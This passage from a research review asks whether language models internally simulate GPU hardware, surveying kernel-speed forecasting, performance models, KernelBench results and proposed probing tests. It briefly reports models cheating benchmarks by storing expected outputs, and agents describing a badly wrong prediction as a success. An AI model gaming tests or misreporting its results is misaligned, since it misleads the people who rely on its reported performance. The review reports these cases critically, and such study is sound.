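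The results for smaller shares are better evidence. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 77% of the best speedup from its top 5% of kernels, whereas a random 5% would include a kernel from the fastest range only about 42% of the time. But Gemini models wrote the test kernels from prompts that gave a target range of speeds, so that the set would include both slow and fast ones. This may have made the kernels unusually easy to tell apart, because code written to be slow may be easy to recognise as slow.

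A harder test used 1,347 edits from real searches for faster kernels, including some on a second type of chip. The models had to pick out the 3% of edits that at least doubled a kernel's speed. The best average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts the right items first, was 0.31, compared with about 0.03 for a random order. Even so, most of the edits that a model flagged would still need measuring.

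A model can defer to a real GPU at the right times only if its confidence indicates which of its forecasts are reliable. Without extra training, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average, and GPT-OSS-20B's by 44. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities cut GPT-OSS-20B's gap to about 34 points. After this training, its more confident forecasts also had smaller errors, almost without exception.

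In an actual search for faster kernels, however, the researchers used the trained model's ranking, not its confidence, to decide what to measure. The model ranked four times as many candidates as the GPU could test, and the researchers measured the top quarter. With the same number of measurements, this search found a faster kernel than an ordinary search on three of the six tasks and did about as well on a fourth. On the other two, its best kernel was 5% and 7% slower. The training kernels came from separate searches on the same six tasks, so the gains from training may not extend to other tasks.

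Two examples of GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning suggest how it makes forecasts. Both concern new versions of a calculation used in predicting protein structures. In one, the model used the fact that the A100 handles 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones to predict a speedup of about 1.3. The measured speedup was 1.71. In the other, it assumed that a PyTorch function was slow and predicted a speedup of more than four. The new version was only 2% faster, because the old function already called the same matrix-multiplication library as its replacement. In both cases, the model applied generalizations about what makes code fast instead of following the kernel's data through the chip.

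### Performance models built by engineers

Engineers can instead build their knowledge of a chip into a predictor, which makes it an explicit model in the sense of the first section. PIPEWEAVE, formerly called SynPerf, has four stages:

1. It divides the kernel into the blocks of work that the chip will hand out.
2. It simulates which processor will receive each block.
3. It counts the operations and bytes for the busiest processor and for the whole chip, and uses formulas like the roofline's to turn them into minimum times.
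4. A small neural network predicts how close the kernel will come to the minimum time.

The table gives the average error in predicted running time for four common types of kernel. NeuSight is an earlier system that also combines formulas with machine learning.

| Predictor | Chips used in training | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Roofline formula alone | 72% | 80% |
| NeuSight | 43% | 47% |
| PIPEWEAVE | 7% | 13% |

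Some of the "other" chips differ less from the training chips than this suggests. The H100 has the same number of processors, memory bandwidth, clock speed and matrix-arithmetic rate as the H800, which was in the training set. Only one of the five test chips belonged to a generation absent from training.

Yao and colleagues tested a new generation more directly. Their formula is

time = max(roofline time × η, t₀)

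where t₀ is the fixed cost of starting a kernel and η is a learned factor for how far the kernel falls short of its roofline limit. They learned η from three older chips and then predicted kernel times on NVIDIA's GB200 using only its published specifications. The average error was 12.1%, compared with 22.0% when they used NeuSight's method for the efficiency factor. With one set of measurements from the GB200 itself, the error fell to 3.8%.

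These systems can handle new chips, but only for the types of kernel their designers have prepared them for. For each type, Zhang and colleagues write 10 to 50 lines of code describing how the kernel divides its work, then train a separate neural network. A language model can attempt a prediction for any code. None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same kernels, so it isn't clear how much less accurate language models are.

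The explicit models also show that accurate predictions can require little simulation. PIPEWEAVE adds up the data that each processor loads and leaves the neural network to learn the effects of caching, without tracking what is in a cache. On 540 matrix multiplications on an A100, its average error was 6.4%. Two systems that model the hardware in more detail had errors of 28.3% and 29.7%, and took at least a thousand times as long.

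So even a language model that predicted running times this well might be applying learned corrections to counts of operations and bytes, rather than simulating the chip internally. None of these studies tests whether predicted times change correctly with what is already in the cache, as in the earlier one-item example.

### Having a language model write the performance model

A language model can also write an explicit performance model and leave the calculation to a computer. In *Rosetta*, Sankaralingam (2026) gives a group of language-model agents a research paper about a new chip or computer system. Some agents write a mathematical description, a Python program that calculates the system's performance, and a plain-English explanation, while others check this work.

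The main rule requires the program to calculate performance from physical quantities, such as the number of cores and the memory bandwidth, and not from the paper's own results. For example, if a paper reports the speed of a system with 20 processing units, the agents may not predict the speed with 8 units by scaling that figure by 8/20. They must derive the speed independently and then compare it with the published figure.

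This approach suits chips that nobody has built yet, because it needs only a description. Sankaralingam did not measure its error in predicting running times. Instead, researchers rated the mathematical descriptions, and those for 10 of 12 well-known papers scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Another agent scored the descriptions for 97 recent conference papers.

A gap between the calculated and published performance can mean that the paper left something out or that the agents made a mistake. In one attempt at modelling Anton, a chip for simulating molecules, the program predicted five to six times the published performance, and the agents described this as a success in their explanation. Rosetta makes three complete attempts at each paper, and the agent that chooses among them rejected this one.

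## Does writing fast code show that a model simulates the chip?

A language model that could simulate a chip internally could predict how fast its code would run without running it. Barnes proposes that future models might write optimal code for new hardware this way, but says the internal simulations they would need remain "a research direction, not a demonstrated capability". An experiment in the same paper suggests how far one current model is from that goal.

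### The kernel that the model least expected

Barnes used tasks from a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *KernelBench*. Each of its 250 tasks gives a model some working code in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and asks for a faster replacement. There are 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The benchmark checks each replacement against the original on five random inputs, then times both. A model's score is

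fastₚ = share of tasks where the new code is correct and more than p times as fast

so fast₀ measures correctness alone, and fast₁ also requires the code to beat PyTorch.

Barnes used the model from the first section, whose kernels were usually correct but rather slow. The model wrote 64 kernels for each of five single-operation tasks, and Barnes repeated the experiment with a second random seed. Barnes discarded the incorrect kernels and compared ways of choosing among the rest. One way was to use the probability that the model had given to each kernel's text.

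| Kernel chosen | How often it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Most expected (highest probability) | 50% |
| Random | 59% |
| Least expected (lowest probability) | 80% |
| Fastest of the three least expected | 100% |

The 80% and 50% success rates come from only ten task-seed pairs covering five tasks, so they represent eight successes and five. A test on the sizes of the speedups gave p = 0.084, so a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the two rules were equally good. When Barnes extended the analysis to more tasks, the least expected kernel won in 6 of the 8 tasks where the kernels' probabilities varied widely, but in only 3 of the other 11. Over all 550 correct kernels in the original analysis, the correlation between log-probability and speedup was −0.047, or practically zero.

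Some of the measurements are also strange. One chosen kernel ran 860 times as fast as PyTorch, even though experts have already optimised PyTorch's individual operations. If memory bandwidth limited that operation, PyTorch would have been using about a thousandth of the bandwidth or less. It seems more likely that the kernel skipped some of the work or that the timing was wrong. Barnes also lists average kernel lengths of 7 to 15 tokens, which is much too short for a complete kernel. The pipeline inserts the model's output into a template, so the model may have supplied only a line or two.

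### Common code or slow code?

Barnes interprets the result as a sign that the model's probabilities reflect how common a piece of code is, not how good it is. Simple code is more common than expert code in the training data, so a model that imitates the data will assign expert code a low probability. The more probable kernels were not faster, although they should have been if the model had estimated each kernel's speed and given the fast ones higher probabilities.

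Even if the effect is real, it has other possible explanations. An unusual optimisation is more likely to contain a mistake, and the model's training gave no reward for incorrect code, so the model may have learned to write safe kernels even if it could predict that others would be faster. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they showed models examples of advanced techniques, the models attempted more ambitious optimisations but more of their kernels failed. There may also be many ways to write a fast kernel, so each version could have a low probability even if the model often writes fast kernels.

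A model may also have information about speed that doesn't affect what it writes. In *GPU Forecasters*, a smaller model from the same family ranked kernels fairly well when the researchers asked it directly for each kernel's speed. Asking Barnes's model to predict the speeds of its own 64 kernels would show whether it has more information about speed than its probabilities suggest.

Barnes suggests that training on measured speeds could eventually build a hardware model into the weights. But when the model trained further on the first five tasks, its share of fast, correct kernels on five other tasks fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. When it trained on the second set instead, its share on the first fell from 37.5% to 31.3%. If the model had been learning how the chip behaves, it should have improved on other operations on the same chip. However, the extra training lasted only a few steps, so longer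 training on more varied tasks might do better.

### Does the code change with the chip?

A simulation of a chip has to depend on the chip's specifications. Ouyang and colleagues added specifications such as memory size and bandwidth to their prompts, which made little difference to the code that Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote. DeepSeek-R1 did respond to them by trying to use the GPU's special matrix instructions in about half of the single-operation matrix multiplication tasks, though most of these attempts failed to compile. All three models date from early 2025 or before.

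*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) removed hardware details from the prompts for a system that optimises loops and found no significant difference in performance. The language model might have been applying general rules about fast code, or the measured times it received after each attempt might have made the hardware specifications unnecessary. The paper notes that distinguishing between these explanations would require prompts with varied specifications.

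*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the input instead. Kernels usually process a matrix one tile at a time, and the best tile size depends on both the matrix and the chip. The researchers used two open models to generate kernels for three operations, each at ten input sizes, with 20 kernels for every size. The kernels used much the same settings regardless of the input size. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Prompts that emphasized the input size made no measurable difference, and the fixed settings made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than necessary.

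These results suggest that the models remembered typical settings rather than calculating suitable ones. In a separate experiment, Redko and colleagues compared language models with MetaSchedule, a conventional program that learns from measured times which version to try next. The language models and MetaSchedule performed about equally well on the benchmark's usual input sizes, but on much smaller inputs MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel 65–71% of the time. Neither experiment included leading models, which might adapt their settings better.

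### Supplying the relevant facts

Models may do better when someone selects the hardware facts for them. Tschand, Awad and colleagues (2025) did this in *SwizzlePerf* for AMD's MI300X, a GPU made of eight dies, each with its own second-level cache. The chip assigns blocks of work to the dies in turn, so neighbouring blocks, which often need the same data, run on different dies. "Swizzling" renumbers the blocks so that blocks sharing data run on the same die.

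The prompt gave the number of dies, their cache sizes, the order in which the chip assigns work and a summary of the kernel's memory use. After each attempt, the model also received the measured cache hit rate. Tschand and colleagues report that 9 of 10 kernels ran faster, with an average speedup of 1.29 times and a maximum of 2.06 times for a matrix-transpose kernel. Neither a version without the hardware facts nor one with more than 10,000 tokens of unfiltered documentation produced a speedup in the main comparison.

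However, the published code casts doubt on these results. One formula for the transpose kernel gives block p the new number

(⌊p/8⌋ mod 8) × T/8 + ⌊p/8⌋

where T is the number of tiles and ⌊p/8⌋ is p/8 rounded down. This gives the same number to every eight consecutive blocks. With 16 tiles, blocks 0 to 7 would all process tile 0, blocks 8 to 15 would all process tile 3, and the other 14 tiles would be left out. Skipping work saves time, and rereading the same data raises the cache hit rate. The formulas printed for four other kernels also give many blocks the same number on large inputs. Tschand and colleagues say that they checked every kernel's output, and they print a second transpose formula that is valid when T is a multiple of eight, so the faulty formulas may not be the ones they timed. Someone would need to rerun the kernels to find out.

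If the speedups are real, they show that a language model can work out a good arrangement of the code from a few well-chosen facts and repeated measurements. A model with its own simulation of the chip would need fewer of both.

### What K-Search calls a world model

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the term "world model" for part of their kernel-writing system in *K-Search*. A language model keeps a tree of optimisation ideas and gives each untried idea a score from 0 to 1 for how promising it looks. The system then repeats three steps:

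1. Choose the idea with the highest score.
2. Write and time kernels that use it, until seven in a row bring no improvement.
3. Show the results to the language model, which adds new ideas, changes scores and removes ideas that no longer look useful.

In one search for a kernel used to run language models, the model first chose to process several parts of the calculation together. It predicted that this would cut memory traffic by a factor of 16 because those parts share data. It later dropped the idea of splitting a long sequence among several blocks, then returned to it and added it to the kernel that already combined the parts. The best kernel was the 102nd of the 120 that the system was allowed to time.

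This "world model" tracks the state of the search: which ideas the system has tried, how well they worked and what to try next. It does not track the state of the chip, such as the contents of its cache. The prediction about memory traffic is closer to a model of hardware, but it only requires counting how often the kernel would load the same data.

K-Search's kernels for four operations averaged 56% of the speed of those in FlashInfer, a library optimised by experts. Two systems that also used a language model but did not rank ideas in this way averaged 27% and 25%. Ranking the ideas probably helped, but K-Search also tries an idea several times before dropping it, which could explain some of the difference.

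### Current results

AI-written kernels have since improved greatly. In a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, the system in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) wrote a mixture-of-experts kernel that ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. A mixture-of-experts layer, used in many language models, sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. K-Search's kernel for this kind of layer had reached only 44% of FlashInfer's speed.

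*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports similar success with attention, one of the operations that experts have optimised most. The kernels its agent wrote averaged 1.10 times the speed of the fastest alternative on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and 1.07 times on the newer Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's library was still faster in many cases, particularly on Blackwell.

Results on KernelBench depend heavily on the baseline and on how strictly correctness is checked. According to *AutoKernel* (2026), a system called CUDA Agent beat PyTorch's compiler on all the single operations and short sequences of operations, and on 92% of the complete networks. But *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that none of seven leading models averaged a speedup above 1 once it checked correctness more strictly and let PyTorch use a faster number format. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. *LLM4LLM* (2026) warns that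 models can also cheat on the benchmark, for example by storing the expected outputs in the code.

Even the best of these kernels are weak evidence of internal simulation, because systems like these can time their kernels and try again. Some of these systems don't rely on the model's judgement about hardware at all. The agent in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) must take every specification from a reference library and justify every change with measurements from a profiler, a tool that records what the chip does while it runs the code.

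### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

In theory, success alone may prove that an agent has a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices encode the dynamics of its environment if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent always sees the full state and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A goal can have up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

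Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for suitable goals can calculate an estimate, P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals that it can't both achieve. Suppose that pressing a button starts a machine 70% of the time. The agent must commit to either at most r starts in 100 presses or more than r. A competent agent will choose "more than r" if r is 50 and "at most r" if r is 90. Its choice switches when r is close to 70, so its choices reveal the probability.

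With P = 0.7, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.065. If the agent succeeds half as often as a perfect one, the bound rises only to 0.092. For one-step goals (n = 1), the formula gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the immediate result of its next action without encoding anything about the probabilities.

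They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities shrank as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

An agent that writes kernels and repeatedly measures them does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it sees running times and perhaps some profiler readings, but not the contents of the cache or the queues of waiting work. If the state were defined as everything the agent has submitted and the results it has received, the theorem might apply to a model of those results, but not to one of what happens inside the chip.

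The range of goals is also too narrow, because the proof needs an agent that chooses well between many carefully constructed alternatives, and a kernel benchmark's only goal is faster code. A program can achieve even that goal by measuring, without a model. If it times eight tile sizes and keeps the fastest, it will find the best of the eight on any chip, but it can't predict how any of them will perform on a chip it hasn't run on.

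*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this line of work to agents that see only their own history and must infer what kind of environment they are in. Such an agent's knowledge of the environment must be in its memory. If the agent writes kernels, that memory could be a log of measured run times, and the language model's weights might contain little about the chip.

An agent that did meet the conditions might still lack a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Richens and colleagues recover the dynamics from the agent's choices, not its activations, and say their proof does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A large enough table of correct choices would satisfy the theorem, but Li and colleagues don't think it is useful to call a table a model.

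### A test with imaginary chips

A better test would remove the measurements and change the chip. Matrix multiplication is a suitable kernel because the effect of tile size is easy to calculate. Suppose the kernel multiplies two n × n matrices of four-byte numbers, using b × b tiles. It performs 2n³ operations. Without reuse in the shared cache, it also moves about 8n³/b bytes from main memory, so doubling the tile width halves the traffic. But one tile from each matrix must fit in a processor's fast local memory, and together the two tiles take up 8b² bytes.

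The table gives the minimum time in milliseconds for n = 4,096, calculated with the roofline formula. The first chip performs 20 trillion operations per second and has 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 32 kilobytes of local memory per processor. The other chips differ from it only as stated.

| Chip | b = 32 | b = 64 | b = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6 | 6.9 | Does not fit |
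| 8 kilobytes of local memory | 8.6 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Twice the arithmetic speed | 8.6 | 4.3 | Does not fit |
| 128 kilobytes of local memory, a quarter of the bandwidth | 34.4 | 17.2 | 8.6 |

The model would receive a chip's specifications and write one kernel without running anything. If it relied on typical settings, as the models in Redko and colleagues' experiment seemed to, it would choose the same tile size for every chip. A model that took the specifications into account would choose tile sizes of 64, 32, 64 and 128. It should also predict that faster arithmetic helps with tiles of 64 but not with tiles of 32. Since these chips do not exist, researchers could check the answers with a timing simulator.

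The test should also include chips with new kinds of component, described only in the prompt. It would have to use a familiar programming language, or else a model could fail just because it didn't know the language. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports results on Ascend chips, which have much less public code than NVIDIA GPUs. A system that works well on NVIDIA GPUs passed at most 14.7% of the Ascend test suite and did not completely solve any of the operations. The result doesn't show whether the models lacked knowledge of the chip or of how to program it.

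A model could pass the tile test by applying the roofline formula, so a further test would need cases where the order of events matters, such as the one-item cache described earlier. A program that reads A, A, B, B fetches data from main memory twice, while one that reads A, B, A, B fetches it four times. Both read each item twice, so counting the reads does not distinguish them. The model should answer immediately in some trials and after written reasoning in others, because written reasoning would let it track the cache in its text. It should not have a code interpreter, since GPT-5.6 Sol used one to write its own cache simulator.

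**Probes.** Researchers could fit a linear probe to a model's activations to predict how many bytes a kernel moves. As a control, they would fit the same kind of probe to the text alone, using word counts, static embeddings and the numbers in the prompt. Pairs of kernels that differ only in the order of two nested loops would make this control stricter. Both versions contain the same words, but one might read a matrix along its rows and the other down its columns. If the GPU fetches 32 bytes at a time and the cache is too small to keep them, the second version moves eight times as much data, because it uses only one of the eight numbers in each fetch.

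No published study appears to have probed a language model for hardware quantities like these or changed them inside the model. In the nearest work, researchers train models to output such quantities as answers. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a model to predict cache hit rates from code but did not examine its activations.

If a probe succeeded, researchers could replace the part of the activations that represents bandwidth with the corresponding part from a prompt about a chip with twice the bandwidth. The model's predicted time for the original chip with tiles of 32 should then fall from 8.6 to 6.9 milliseconds. With tiles of 64, it should stay at 6.9 milliseconds because arithmetic already sets the minimum. An edit that only made the model more inclined to answer "faster" would lower both predictions. The bandwidth edit also shouldn't change the model's predictions of the numbers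 the kernel computes.
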